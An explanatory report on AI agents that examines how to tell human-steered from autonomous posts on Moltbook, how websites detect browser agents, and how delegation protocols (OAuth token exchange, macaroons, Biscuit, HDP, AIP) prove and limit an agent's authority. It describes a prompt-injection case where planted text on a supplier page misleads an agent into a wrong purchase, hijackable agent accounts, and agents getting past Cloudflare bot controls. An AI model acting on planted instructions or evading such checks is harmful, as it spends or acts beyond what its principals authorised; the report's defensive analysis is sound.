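A low coefficient is also hard to interpret. A person can write posts in advance and schedule them at even intervals, and an agent that posts at regular intervals may be following detailed human instructions. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) points out that people write the files that set the beliefs, personality and posting rules of Moltbook's agents. Moltbook also suggested topics, such as something the agent had helped its human with that day. An agent that posted on this topic every four hours would count as autonomous, even though its owner had chosen its opinions and the site had chosen its subject. At best, the measure detects a person stepping in around the time of a post.

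Li tested whether timing was associated with two other sets of signs of human involvement. The first came from the text: advertising, phrases that report a finished task, and exaggerated talk about being an AI. The second came from the Twitter accounts of the agents' owners, such as their number of followers. Neither set had a statistically significant association with timing. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was 0.04 for both.

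Li concludes that the signals capture separate aspects of human influence. They may, but the result would be the same if some signals didn't measure human influence at all. Text on Moltbook is hard to interpret. Holtz (2026) found in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* that 34.1% of messages in the first three and a half days were exact duplicates. Some text also repeated a phrase many times, and Holtz could not easily tell whether this was coordinated spam or a malfunctioning model.

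### The shutdown

Since the other signals did not support the timing measure, Li relied mainly on a natural experiment. A security breach forced Moltbook offline for 44 hours, according to the paper. The site reset every agent's login token before reopening on 3 February, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the site reopened, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes the earlier return of the irregular accounts as confirmation that people were steering them.

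But the reset affected regular and irregular agents alike. The order in which the agents returned shows which owners were paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let an agent write its own posts.

The shutdown could also have made regular accounts look irregular. An agent with forty intervals of exactly four hours and a single gap of 44 hours has a coefficient of 1.24, so it counts as human-influenced. Any account that posted both before the shutdown and soon after it would have such a gap. Li describes excluding intervals shorter than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. If Li made none, the shutdown alone might explain much of the 87.7%.

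The paper's account of these days is also inconsistent. It reports in one place that human-influenced accounts returned first, and in another that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before people did, without needing manual reconnection. The overall share of irregular accounts is 36.9% in this comparison but 54.8% in the main results. The exact times given for the shutdown run from 31 January to 3 February, about 68 hours, but the introduction gives a start date of 1 February, which would make it 44 hours. With either start date, the site should have been closed on 2 February, yet Zerhoudi and colleagues found a spike in activity that day.

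Li reports finishing the work in under three weeks, with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Li also acknowledges a more basic limitation. The classification could not be checked against posts known to be human-prompted or autonomous, so its accuracy is unknown. 10a Labs cite Li's estimate but say that their own findings on malicious posts do not depend on it.

### Six viral themes

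Li also searched for the first appearance of six themes that had attracted attention outside the site, and checked how regularly the account behind each one posted. Claims of consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency promotion all began with accounts that posted irregularly. Anti-human manifestos began with an account whose posting pattern was ambiguous, but they fell from 0.43% of posts before the breach to 0.06% after the restart, which Li took as evidence that they needed human effort. Li attributed the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's own instructions and reached no conclusion about talk of secret languages.

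No theme began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li treats this as an important result. But only four of the six accounts that started themes had a usable timing score, and autonomous accounts were so rare that four scored accounts picked at random would have a 51% chance of including none. Three of the four were irregular, which is also unremarkable because more than half of all scored accounts were irregular.

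The fall in popularity isn't much better evidence, since interest in a joke religion may fade without anyone reducing their effort. Use of "my human" also fell, from 17.2% to 4.4%, which Li attributed to a disruption to the site's automated suggestions. Language models easily write posts that connect quantum computing, neuroscience and AI, so these connections are weak evidence for Li's view that the first post on consciousness was too sophisticated to have come from an agent without careful human work.

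Tracing individual posts gave more direct evidence. According to Li, Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on Moltbook. For those screenshots, this is far stronger evidence than a timing score, but it doesn't show how many other posts people wrote.

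### The exposed database

*Hacking Moltbook* (2026), by the cloud security company Wiz, reports that anyone could read and change Moltbook's database without logging in, a flaw that would have undermined even a perfect classifier. The database contained the keys that let agents post, so an outsider could take over any account. Wiz confirmed that it could edit existing posts by changing one. Even without a stolen key, a person could publish as an "agent" by sending the site a simple web request. Gal Nagli, who leads Wiz's work on exposed systems, told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post was written by an agent or by a person posing as one.

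Moltbook closed the security holes within hours of Wiz's first message on 31 January. Li dates the first posts of four themes to between 28 and 30 January, before the fix, so the name on each of those posts is weak evidence of which agent, if any, wrote it.

The database also listed only about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, or roughly 88 agents each. Wiz concluded that the site was "largely humans operating fleets of bots". That fairly describes who owned the accounts, but an owner can leave all 88 agents to run by themselves. Most of the accounts may have been idle, since Li found posts or comments from only 55,932 of them. The ratio is good evidence that Moltbook's agent count was inflated, but it helps little in determining whether a person or an agent wrote a given post.

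Timing is more useful for showing that accounts work together. Four accounts wrote 131,399 comments, about 32% of those Li collected up to 5 February. When two or more of them commented on the same post, the median gap was 12 seconds. Independent accounts would be unlikely to keep to this pattern on 877 posts. Li infers that one person controlled all four, although the comments varied enough to have come from several operators. It is still unclear whether that person wrote the comments, wrote a prompt or only started a script.

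### How often a verdict would be right

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the accounts it flags if autonomous accounts are rare. Consider a detector that flags 90% of autonomous accounts (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of the others (its specificity). In a sample of 1,000 accounts, of which 150 (15%) are autonomous, it would correctly flag 135 of the 150 and wrongly flag 85 of the other 850. Only 135 of the 220 accounts flagged, or about 61%, would be autonomous.

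The detector is much more reliable when it labels an account as not autonomous. It gives 780 accounts that label and is right about 765 of them, or 98%. A platform could reasonably use such a detector to choose accounts for a closer look, but if it penalized every flagged account, almost two in five penalties would fall on accounts that are not autonomous.

The detector also flags 22% of the accounts, although only 15% are autonomous. Li's 15.3% is likewise the share that the method flagged, not the true share. If the method had the same error rates as this imaginary detector, the true share would be about 6.6%, and only about 39% of its "autonomous" verdicts would be right. We can't correct Li's figure because we don't know the method's actual error rates.

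### Recognising browser agents

Besides the time of a post, a website can record key presses, scrolling, mouse movements, and technical details of the visitor's browser and connection. In 2026, two teams tested whether such data could distinguish people from agents that operate a browser. Unlike Li, they knew whether a person or an agent had produced each session.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared how seven agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a website built for the study. Each agent made about 1,000 visits. The agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked, while people moved the mouse across the page. People held keys down for longer and typed with far more variation. Some agents pasted their text or filled in a field without typing.

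A classifier trained on this behaviour had an F1 score above 0.99, where 1 means it classified every session correctly. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the third, the score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on which task they held back. A detector trained on a website's checkout page could therefore do much worse on the same site's forum.

Adding technical details of the browser raised these scores to between 0.93 and 0.97. Some of the improvement may have come from recognising the machines, because the agents ran on a few test machines or their providers' servers, while the students used their own computers. Wang and colleagues also warn that people and agents could have the same browser details in ordinary use, although they didn't in the experiment.

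*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents with 30 people on seven pages, running each agent 30 times. Sessions could all be classified correctly from behaviour. Request timing alone was 86% accurate overall but poor at recognising people, with an F1 score of 0.54. Li used timing differently, but this result is another reason for caution about identifying people by timing.

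A classifier appeared to recognise people well from details of the network connection. However, the participants all used the research team's laptop to protect their privacy, so the classifier could have learned to recognise the laptop instead. When Kang and colleagues removed the features most likely to reveal the source, the score for recognising people from the encrypted connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioural result does not depend on those features, but it comes from only seven short pages, some of them designed to bring out differences between agents.

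Neither team tested agents whose makers were trying to disguise them. Kang and colleagues accept that their method would fail against an agent that copied human behaviour perfectly, and Wang and colleagues expect an arms race. Some behaviour is already easy to change. When agents in the forum task were prompted to type their text instead of pasting it, Claude switched from filling in the field directly to pressing keys, though it typed much faster than any person could.

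Both studies also assign each session to either a person or an agent, with no category for sessions in which both act. A user might log in, let the agent fill a basket and then take over to check out. A detector could perhaps divide such a session into parts, but neither study tested this.

The detectors recognise who operated the browser, which may not be who made the decision. If Dana confirms an order on her phone and C then places it, the supplier sees the same clicks as if C had acted without asking. If C recommends an item and Dana types the order herself, a detector will correctly report that a person placed the order, although the agent chose the item. More data from the supplier's website would not resolve either case, because the decision was made elsewhere.

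### Agents that identify themselves

If agents identified themselves, a website would not have to guess whether a person or an agent was acting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025 and found that most do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. The index relies on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests of what the agents send. Only four developers gave substantive comments on their entries, so some agents may disclose more than is documented.

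At least one prominent agent, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, has identified itself to a website. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, logged a visit from it and found its identity in the headers, the technical information that a browser sends with each request. Other agents' headers are less specific. In the tests by Kang and colleagues, every request from the Claude and Gemini agents revealed a "headless" browser, one that runs without a visible window. A website could reasonably infer from this that the visitor was automated, but not whose agent it was.

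In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer, the index's lead author, says that website operators can no longer tell human visitors, legitimate agents and content-scraping bots apart. His claim is too strong for the laboratory results, but it fits what Wang and colleagues found when they tested a tool that websites use. They turned on the free controls against AI bots from Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for many websites, and six of the seven agents still completed their tasks. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which is on Cloudflare's public list of verified bots, so Wang and colleagues think it was probably blocked because it identified itself.

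If so, the agent that identified itself was blocked, while those that didn't got through. Developers will have little reason to disclose their agents as long as websites respond mainly by blocking them. A lawsuit over an undisclosed shopping agent suggests that developers and websites are far from agreeing on the rules. Disclosure may become more attractive if websites give identified agents access that they deny to unknown ones.

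A name in a header is also easy to fake. Web Bot Auth, an emerging system, lets an agent sign its requests cryptographically, which makes impersonation much harder. But it is voluntary, and four of the seven agents that Wang and colleagues studied did not use it. Dana's supplier could use such a signature to identify the agent that sent the €580 order, but would still need separate proof that Dana had authorised the agent to spend the money.

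## How can an agent prove on whose authority it acts?

Dana's supplier needs to know whether C's €580 order carries Dana's authority, and how far that authority goes. Designers of file servers faced the same problem decades ago. A user would log in to one computer and run a program that requested a file from a second computer. The second computer had to determine whose permissions applied to a request from a program on a machine it might not trust. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992), in *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, set out a theory of how to do this and described a system they had built on it.

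### Acting as someone and acting for someone

The theory's central relation is "speaks for". One party speaks for another if everyone can treat the first party's statements as the second party's own. An encryption key speaks for its owner, and a member of a group speaks for the group. The relation can form chains. If a key speaks for Dana and Dana speaks for the laboratory's buyers, the key speaks for the buyers. A server can therefore start from something it can check, such as a signature, and follow the chain to a name on its access list.

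Anyone may let another party speak for them, but unless they restrict this, it passes on all their authority. If Dana let agent A speak for her, A could do whatever Dana can do, and a server could not tell the two apart. Lampson and colleagues mention ways to limit this, such as restricting it to certain requests or handing over only a role. For example, "Dana as buyer" has less authority than Dana.

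For delegation, they define a separate party, "A for Dana". A server can give this party its own, smaller set of rights, and the server's log will contain both names. Dana first states that A may act for her, and A then accepts. Both must consent because both contribute to each later request. A makes each request by quoting Dana. The quotation alone proves nothing, since A could be mistaken or lying, but Dana's earlier statement gives the server a reason to accept it.

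Dana's statement expires after a short time, such as 30 minutes, and A has to ask for a new one before then. When a user logs out, the workstation deletes the key it needs for renewal, so it can act for the user only until the current statement expires. This works well for a person at a desk. For jobs that continue after logout, Lampson and colleagues suggested an always-available service that would renew the user's credentials, but they had not worked out the details. An agent that buys supplies all week while Dana is busy elsewhere is doing this kind of job.

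### Token exchange in OAuth

OAuth lets a person connect an app to an online calendar without giving the app a password. The person approves the connection, an authorization server issues a token to the app, and the calendar service accepts the token. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), an internet standard also known as RFC 8693, extends this to longer chains by letting a program send a token it holds to the authorization server and receive another for a different service.

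The standard supports both ways of acting. In impersonation, the new token names only Dana. Its scope may be narrow, but within that scope the supplier cannot distinguish the agent from Dana. In delegation, the token names Dana as the subject and the agent as the actor, in a field called "act". To get such a token, A sends the server one token representing Dana and another representing A. Dana's token can also name in advance who may act on her behalf.

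If A passes the order to C, the server can issue a token that names C as the current actor and lists A inside C's entry as an earlier actor. The supplier could then read the whole path from Dana through A to C. A further delegation would add another layer.

However, the standard makes earlier actors "informational only". When a service decides whether to grant access, it must consider the token's main fields (such as Dana's name, the scope and the expiry time) and the current actor, and ignore everyone in between. This keeps access rules simple, but a supplier that distrusted A would have no basis under the standard for refusing an order that came through A.

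The standard also lets whoever runs the authorization server decide whether to name an actor in the token and whether to issue a narrower token at each step. The old and new tokens are not closely linked, so if Dana cancels the first one, C's token stays valid unless the provider has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

### Tokens that the holder can narrow

With token exchange, A has to contact the authorization server each time it gives C less authority than A has. Capability tokens remove this step because they carry a permission together with its limits, and the holder can add further limits without contacting the issuer.

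*Macaroons*, a paper Google published in 2014, describes one design that uses tokens similar to web cookies. Each token, called a macaroon, contains restrictions, called caveats, on who may use it, when, where and for what purpose, and a service should accept it only if these are met. A function called an HMAC protects the caveats by combining a key and a message into a short code that nobody can compute without the key.

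Suppose a payment service has a secret key *k* and issues a macaroon to A. The service computes *t*₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier) and gives A the identifier and *t*₀. To restrict the macaroon with a caveat, A computes *t*₁ = HMAC(*t*₀, "at most €600") and gives C the identifier, the caveat and *t*₁, but not *t*₀. C can add another caveat in the same way, using *t*₁ as the key. C cannot remove A's caveat, because that would require *t*₀, which nobody can compute from *t*₁. When C presents the macaroon, the service repeats the calculation from *k* and checks that the result matches the final code C presented.

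Hacking Distributed (2014), a blog on computer systems, gives the example of a start-up that promises to read only a user's address book. With a macaroon, the user could limit the start-up's token to the address book and would not need to rely on the promise.

Anyone who checks a macaroon needs the secret key *k*, and anyone with *k* can also forge macaroons. This is acceptable when the payment service checks its own tokens, but the service could not safely give *k* to every supplier.

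Biscuit, a later open-source format, avoids this with public-key signatures. The issuer signs the first block of the token with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. The block also includes the public half of a new key pair, and the holder receives the private half. To add a restriction, the holder uses that private key to sign a new block, which includes another new public key for the next holder. If anyone alters or removes a block within the chain, the signatures no longer match. The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts the project, lists a major release in June 2025 and a progress review in July 2026.

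### A signed record of each step

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol (HDP) is meant to record which person authorised a task and which agents passed it on, whereas a capability token limits what its holder may do. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a single token that grows as the task moves from agent to agent. The token has five parts besides a version number.

The token's header contains an identifier, the times of issue and expiry, and a session number. By default, the token lasts 24 hours. The company issuing the token and the system running the agents agree on the session number separately, before the token is created, so that a thief cannot use the token in another session.

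The principal field identifies the person who gave the authority. It can contain an email address or, to protect the person's privacy, an identifier that means nothing outside the company.

The scope field records what the person authorised. It must include a statement of intent in ordinary language, a confidentiality level for the data, and whether the agent may send data over the network or store it. It can also list permitted tools and resources and set a maximum number of steps, or "hops". It has no field for an amount of money, so Dana's €1,000 limit would have to go in the statement of intent.

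The chain field begins empty. Each agent that receives the task adds an entry with a sequence number, the agent's name and type, the time, a summary of the intended action, and the number of the entry it follows. Each entry has a signature that covers that entry, all earlier entries and the original signature. The original signature is the final part of the token and covers the header, principal and scope.

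The recipient checks the token in seven steps:

1. The version is one that the recipient supports.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The original signature is valid.
4. The entries are in order, with none missing or repeated.
5. The signature on each entry is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the maximum.
7. The session number matches the current session.

The recipient can do this offline because it requires only the issuer's public key, the session number and a clock. But an outside supplier would not be part of Dana's session and would have to learn the session number some other way. The protocol therefore suits agents inside one company better than it suits a sale between strangers.

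Dalugoda writes that checking a token with ten hops takes under 2 milliseconds and that the token is 4 to 8 kilobytes, but describes no benchmark for these figures. The time is plausible because the token has eleven signatures, each of which takes under a tenth of a millisecond to check.

Dalugoda's first version has more serious limits. The issuer's key signs every entry, so a valid entry for agent C proves that the issuer recorded C's involvement, not that C produced the entry. Agents could sign for themselves if they held the issuer's key, but any of them could then forge entries for the others. Without it, they would have to contact the issuer at every hop, and only checking the entries could be done offline. Dalugoda plans to give agents separate keys in the next version.

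The seven steps also seem to miss the removal of the last entry in the chain. Removing an entry from the middle breaks every signature after it, but removing the last one leaves a shorter chain in which all the signatures are still valid. C could delete its own entry and present a token that ends with A.

The protocol records scope but does not enforce it. Dalugoda leaves other software to check whether an action fits the scope. The token has a place only for Dana's original scope. If A limits C to €600, that limit can appear only as text in the summary of an action, where no program is required to look for it.

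### Enforcing narrower scopes

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) presents the Agent Identity Protocol, in which each delegation can be checked. For chains of agents, the protocol uses Biscuit tokens. The person or system that starts the task signs the first block, which sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. An agent that passes the task on adds a block, signed with its own key, that names the recipient, narrows the scope and gives a reason. The last agent may add a block about the result, as part of the record of what happened after authority was granted.

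Attenuation requires each scope in a delegation chain to be a subset of the one before it. If *S*₀ is the scope that Dana gave A, and *S*₁ is the scope that A gave C, then *S*₁ must be a subset of *S*₀. Each tool on the later list must also be on the earlier one, and later amounts and expiry times must not exceed the earlier ones.

In Dana's case, the first block would let A search for and buy supplies until the end of the week, with a budget of €1,000. A's block would let C spend up to €600 with named suppliers over the next hour, and would state a reason such as "order reagents". A supplier that receives C's order looks up the laboratory's public key and checks Dana's signature, then A's. It confirms that A was entitled to delegate, that C's permissions fall within A's, that A gave a reason, and that neither block has expired. The €580 order passes every check, which establishes that C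 had authority to place an order of this size, but not that C chose the right goods.

A program can easily check whether one permission falls within another when both are defined by tools, amounts and dates, but it cannot reliably decide whether an instruction in ordinary language, such as "materials for Tuesday's experiment", falls within "routine supplies". *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary language is too ambiguous to serve as a security control alone. It proposes that a language model translate the user's instructions into structured rules about which files, sites and services the agent may use, and that the user review the rules before they take effect. Ordinary software would then enforce them, so even an agent that had been tricked could not reach anything beyond what the rules allow. The user's review is a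 weak point because people who see many such requests tend to approve them without reading them.

Prakash measured the overhead of AIP on one laptop-class machine. A token for a single delegation took 0.05 milliseconds to check in Rust and 0.19 in Python. Each further delegation added about 340 to 380 bytes, and a chain of five took less than a millisecond to check. In ten runs with two agents based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a task that took about 2.7 seconds, an increase of less than 0.1 per cent. The tests did not include long-distance network traffic or sustained load, but signature checks are unlikely to slow an agent down noticeably.

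The security test is weaker evidence. AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, while ordinary signed tokens stopped two-thirds. But the attempts consisted of six attacks, chosen by Prakash and repeated 100 times each, and a program that rejects a forged signature once will normally reject it every time. Ordinary tokens missed two of the attacks, exceeding the maximum number of delegations and leaving the reason blank, because they have no rules about either. The test shows that the software applies AIP's rules correctly, but not how the protocol would fare against an inventive attacker.

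### Whose signature starts the chain?

A valid signature shows that somebody used a particular private key. The supplier must also find out whether the key is Dana's and whether Dana may spend the laboratory's money.

HDP assumes that the recipient already has the issuer's public key, which the issuer can publish at a standard web address. In AIP, an organisation publishes its keys in a signed document on its own website. If an attacker hijacked the web address and supplied a false document, Prakash expects the signature to expose the forgery. But the attacker could replace the key along with the signature, so the signature would protect only a supplier that already knew the real key.

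South and colleagues rely instead on the companies that already handle logins. Their scheme extends OpenID Connect, the addition to OAuth that websites use for "sign in with" buttons, and involves three tokens. The first is the ordinary login token, which identifies the user. The second identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limitations. The third is the delegation itself, signed by the user. It refers to the other two tokens so that nobody can attach Dana's permission to a different agent. It also sets out the scope, the expiry time and, if needed, an address where a service can check whether the delegation has been cancelled. The supplier would trust the login provider to identify Dana, as it may already do for human customers. The design describes a single step from a user to an agent, so the laboratory would need something more to cover the step from A to C.

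None of this shows that the laboratory allows Dana to spend €1,000. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a design paper by executives of the identity company ChainIT, starts from a record of who in an organisation may approve what. In its example, a finance director may approve payments of up to $100,000, but needs a second approver above $25,000. The same record lets her authorise a purchasing agent to pay approved cloud vendors up to $5,000 at a time and $25,000 a month. The agent may not delegate further. If the company changes the director's powers, the change affects what the agent can do from then on.

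### Withdrawing authority

Suppose Dana discovers the planted text at noon on Wednesday and wants to stop every agent at once. Most of the designs cannot do this, because a recipient that checks a token offline cannot learn that she has withdrawn her authority, so they rely on expiry instead. Prakash recommends lifetimes of under an hour, so C might be able to buy until nearly one o'clock. With HDP's default setting, C's token might work until the next day, unless the session ended first. Each Biscuit token has an identifier that a service could add to a list of cancelled tokens, but the project's description, as copied on RustRepo, leaves others to maintain the list.

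A short lifetime limits the damage but requires frequent renewal, which fails if Dana's system is offline. A live check before each purchase works faster but blocks all purchases while the checking service is down. Lampson and colleagues observed that making one service both highly secure and always available is very hard. They proposed that a well-protected service make a long-lived statement of authority and a more accessible one countersign it for a short period. An attacker who takes over the countersigning service can at worst delay the withdrawal of authority.

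Blackburn and colleagues propose stricter checks of an agent's authority for riskier actions. For a small payment to a known supplier, a recent signed statement that the authority is still valid would be enough. A large payment, a new supplier or an irreversible transfer would require a live check.

Expiry also doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen token before it expires. Many OAuth tokens are bearer tokens, which can be used by anyone who has them. Flanagan (2026) compares them to cash in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*. OAuth already has an option that requires the agent to prove it holds a particular key, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

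### What attenuation misses

Every delegation in Dana's laboratory was valid, yet C and D together spent €1,080, which was €80 more than authorised. Attenuation compares each scope only with the one above it, not C's with D's, so better signatures would not have prevented the overspending. If A had given ten sub-agents €600 each, all ten would have passed the test and together they could have spent €6,000.

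One answer is to require that the limits A hands out add up to no more than A's own. With €500 each, C's wrong order would have failed and D's correct one would have gone through. But under a fixed split, one agent can't use money that another doesn't need. The rule is also hard to verify. The supplier sees the chain from Dana to C, which doesn't mention D, so it can't tell whether A has promised the same money twice.

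An agent can overspend even with a single token. In AIP, the program that checks the token compares each purchase with the budget but does not add up earlier purchases, so C might place two €580 orders with the same €600 token. Prakash says the software running the agents has to keep the total.

Tying the authority to one exact purchase solves part of the problem. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as Blackburn and colleagues describe it, records the user's permission in a signed "mandate". The mandate includes a hash, a short code computed from the transaction details. If anyone changes the item or price after Dana has signed, the hash no longer matches and the payment should fail. The protocol also returns a receipt. But a mandate for C's order contains nothing about D's, so two valid mandates could together still exceed Dana's budget. A mandate could also be reused if nobody checks whether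 it has already been used. Blackburn and colleagues cite a proposed addition that would let each mandate work only once.

To enforce a total spending limit, some service has to track what has been spent. Suppose a payment service holds Dana's €1,000 as a shared balance, and C and D ask to buy at the same moment. If the service only reads the balance for each request, both orders appear affordable and both go through, even if together they exceed €1,000. The service therefore has to check the balance and set the money aside in one operation that no other request can interrupt.

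*Provable Authority* builds its payment process around such a reservation. The agent proposes an exact transaction, and the service computes a hash of the payer, recipient, amount and other details. The service checks the agent's authority and reserves the money, then obtains any human approval the payment needs. It issues a credential only after these steps. The credential works once, only for that transaction, and expires within minutes. The payment system recomputes the hash from the actual payment instruction and refuses to proceed if the two hashes differ. In the paper's example, an agent submits two $4,000 payments at once with $5,000 left in its monthly allowance. The service reserves money for one and refuses the other.

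In Dana's laboratory, if C's request arrives first, the service reserves €580 and leaves €420, which is too little for D's €500 order. If D's request arrives first, €500 remains and C's order fails. The shared balance keeps spending within Dana's limit either way, but it doesn't ensure that the agents spend the money well. Which order succeeds depends on timing, and if C's request is first, the laboratory receives the wrong goods and the correct order fails.

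The service also has to handle payments whose outcome is unknown. If the connection to the bank fails just after C's order, the bank may or may not have paid. Releasing the €580 could allow overspending, and retrying the payment could pay the supplier twice. Blackburn and colleagues require the payment system to find out whether the bank paid before it sends anything new.

The paper comes from a company that sells such services, and it reports no measurements. Its basic point does not depend on the product, since a prepaid card with €1,000 on it would also have stopped the second order. But every purchase has to go through an online service that tracks the current balance, which gives up the offline checking that HDP and AIP were designed to allow. An agent may not need both offline checking and a live balance for the same action. B only looks up prices and could use an offline token all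 week, while C and D would need a reservation each time they buy.

| Design | Who signs a further delegation | Who can narrow the scope | How authority ends early | Limit on combined spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Authorization server | Authorization server | Provider may pass on a cancellation | None in the standard |
| Biscuit | Current holder | Current holder | Separate list of cancelled tokens | None |
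| HDP, first version | Issuer | Nobody after issue | End of session | None |
| AIP | Delegating agent | Delegating agent | Mostly waits for expiry | Left to the software running the agents |
| South and colleagues | Not covered by the three tokens | User | Address for checking cancellation | Left to the service |
| Provable Authority | Forbidden in the paper's example | Person who delegates | Status check before payment | Shared balance |

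### Extending OAuth or replacing it

Engineers disagree about whether agents need new protocols or additions to OAuth. South and colleagues favour additions because OAuth and OpenID Connect have been used for years, many software libraries support them, and companies already know how to renew and cancel their tokens. A supplier could accept agents by adapting a login system it already runs.

Prakash argues that OAuth is poorly suited to chains of agents because each organisation needs an authorization server, organisations have to arrange in advance to trust one another's tokens, and an agent cannot narrow its own token offline. These are real limits for a laboratory whose agents deal with dozens of unfamiliar suppliers. Nested "act" entries can record the original chain, so Prakash overstates the problem in claiming that token exchange leaves no record of it. A better criticism is that these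 entries are optional and that services must ignore them when granting access.

Prakash also compares ten existing approaches on seven properties and finds that only AIP has all seven. But Prakash chose the properties and designed AIP to have them, so the comparison is a fair summary of what AIP offers but poor evidence that agents need all seven. Prakash accepts that OAuth is still the better choice for people logging in to services within a single organisation.

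A more radical proposal, in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), is for agents to create their own identifiers from cryptographic keys. Anyone can copy an agent, run thousands of identical copies and delete them moments later, and the paper argues that a central registrar cannot keep up with this across platforms that do not trust each other. Ramil and colleagues would also tie each identity to a fingerprint of the agent's model and to the agent's behaviour. This could help where no common authority exists, as in cryptocurrency trading. Dana's supplier, however, wants to know which laboratory will pay, and it cannot learn that from an identifier the agent made for itself unless the identifier is linked to a known person or organisation. Ramil and colleagues include such a link, and they would let people continue to log in through OAuth.

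The two approaches can be combined. Madden (2024) notes that an OAuth server can deliver a Biscuit token and that macaroons can carry the usual OAuth fields as caveats, but lists the lack of a standard among the reasons not to use macaroons. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. According to Prakash, the paper proposes macaroon-based tokens for agents but provides no working implementation. A token cannot settle how far responsibility moves with authority, because that depends on law and on the contracts between the parties.

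OAuth is much further along in standardization than the newer proposals. Its token exchange has been an approved standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) since 2020. Most of the newer proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit and that expire after about six months unless renewed. HDP was submitted as an individual draft, without endorsement from an IETF working group.

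Two other individual drafts propose changes to fix token exchange itself. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to describe who is acting for whom across organisations. It dates from April and was due to expire on 1 November. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for preserving and checking the whole chain of actors. It offers six variants, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify the chain or must trust it. This draft, by employees of Oracle, JPMorgan Chase, Telefónica and Aryaka, dates from June and expires on 17 December 2026.

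The IETF's OAuth group held several meetings in September 2026 and scheduled more for October, partly because software agents now act with less human involvement. Flanagan, who follows the group's work, cautions that discussing a proposal there does not make it a standard. One September meeting covered tying tokens to keys, which would make stolen tokens less useful but would not by itself record a chain of delegation.

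Adoption is further behind than design. The Model Context Protocol, which many developers use to connect agents to tools, added OAuth as an option, but Prakash cites a 2025 scan that found no authentication on any of about 2,000 of its servers. Dalugoda notes that ChatGPT's agent was the only one of the 30 products in the AI Agent Index that signed its requests cryptographically. For now, an order like C's would probably reach the supplier through Dana's own account, with no sign that an agent had placed it.

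## What must be recorded to show who did what?

C's token can show that C had permission to spend up to €600, but not whether C spent anything, because the token would look the same if C had placed no order, or two. To find out why the wrong goods arrived, Dana needs evidence of what A told C, which pages C read, who chose the item, whether anyone approved it and what the supplier received. An agent may also act after its authority has ended, or hold authority that it never uses. An investigator therefore needs a record of what the agent was permitted to do, a record of what it did, and some way to match them.

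### A vocabulary for provenance

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published PROV, a standard for describing where a piece of data came from. PROV uses three basic types. An entity is a thing, such as a file, a web page or an order. An activity takes place over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity. Agents include people and organisations as well as software, so Dana is one too.

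In slightly simplified PROV notation, C's €580 order looks like this:

```
agent(Dana, type = Person)
agent(A, type = SoftwareAgent)
agent(C, type = SoftwareAgent)

entity(instruction-to-C)
entity(supplier-page)
entity(order-580)

activity(assign-order)
wasAssociatedWith(assign-order, A)
wasGeneratedBy(instruction-to-C, assign-order)

activity(place-order)
wasAssociatedWith(place-order, C)
used(place-order, instruction-to-C)
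used(place-order, supplier-page)
wasGeneratedBy(order-580, place-order)

actedOnBehalfOf(C, A, place-order)
actedOnBehalfOf(A, Dana, assign-order)
```

An investigator can trace the order back to the activity that produced it, then to A's instruction and the supplier's page, which contained the planted text. The last two lines give the delegation chain from C through A to Dana.

These statements show that C used the page, but not that the page changed C's choice. PROV has a separate relation for that, "was derived from", which can't be inferred merely because an activity used one thing and produced another. Someone has to judge whether the order depended on the planted text and, if so, add the statement. The "acted on behalf of" relation includes no spending limit or expiry time, although a company could add them as extra details. Under PROV's definition of delegation, the party who delegates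 keeps some responsibility for the outcome, but this is a convention for describing data and doesn't determine what Dana owes anyone.

The "place-order" activity doesn't record the model call that led to the order. PROV-AGENT, an extension that Renan Souza and colleagues published in 2025, records each model call as a separate activity, with the prompt as input, the response as output, and a link to the tool the agent was using. If C's prompt contained the planted text and the response named the wrong item, the mistake occurred in the model call. If the response named the right item, the investigator should check the ordering tool.

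Souza and colleagues designed PROV-AGENT for scientific projects, where one agent's error can become another agent's input. A project can install the same recording software at all of its sites, but Dana can't install it at the supplier's site.

### Separate records, joined later

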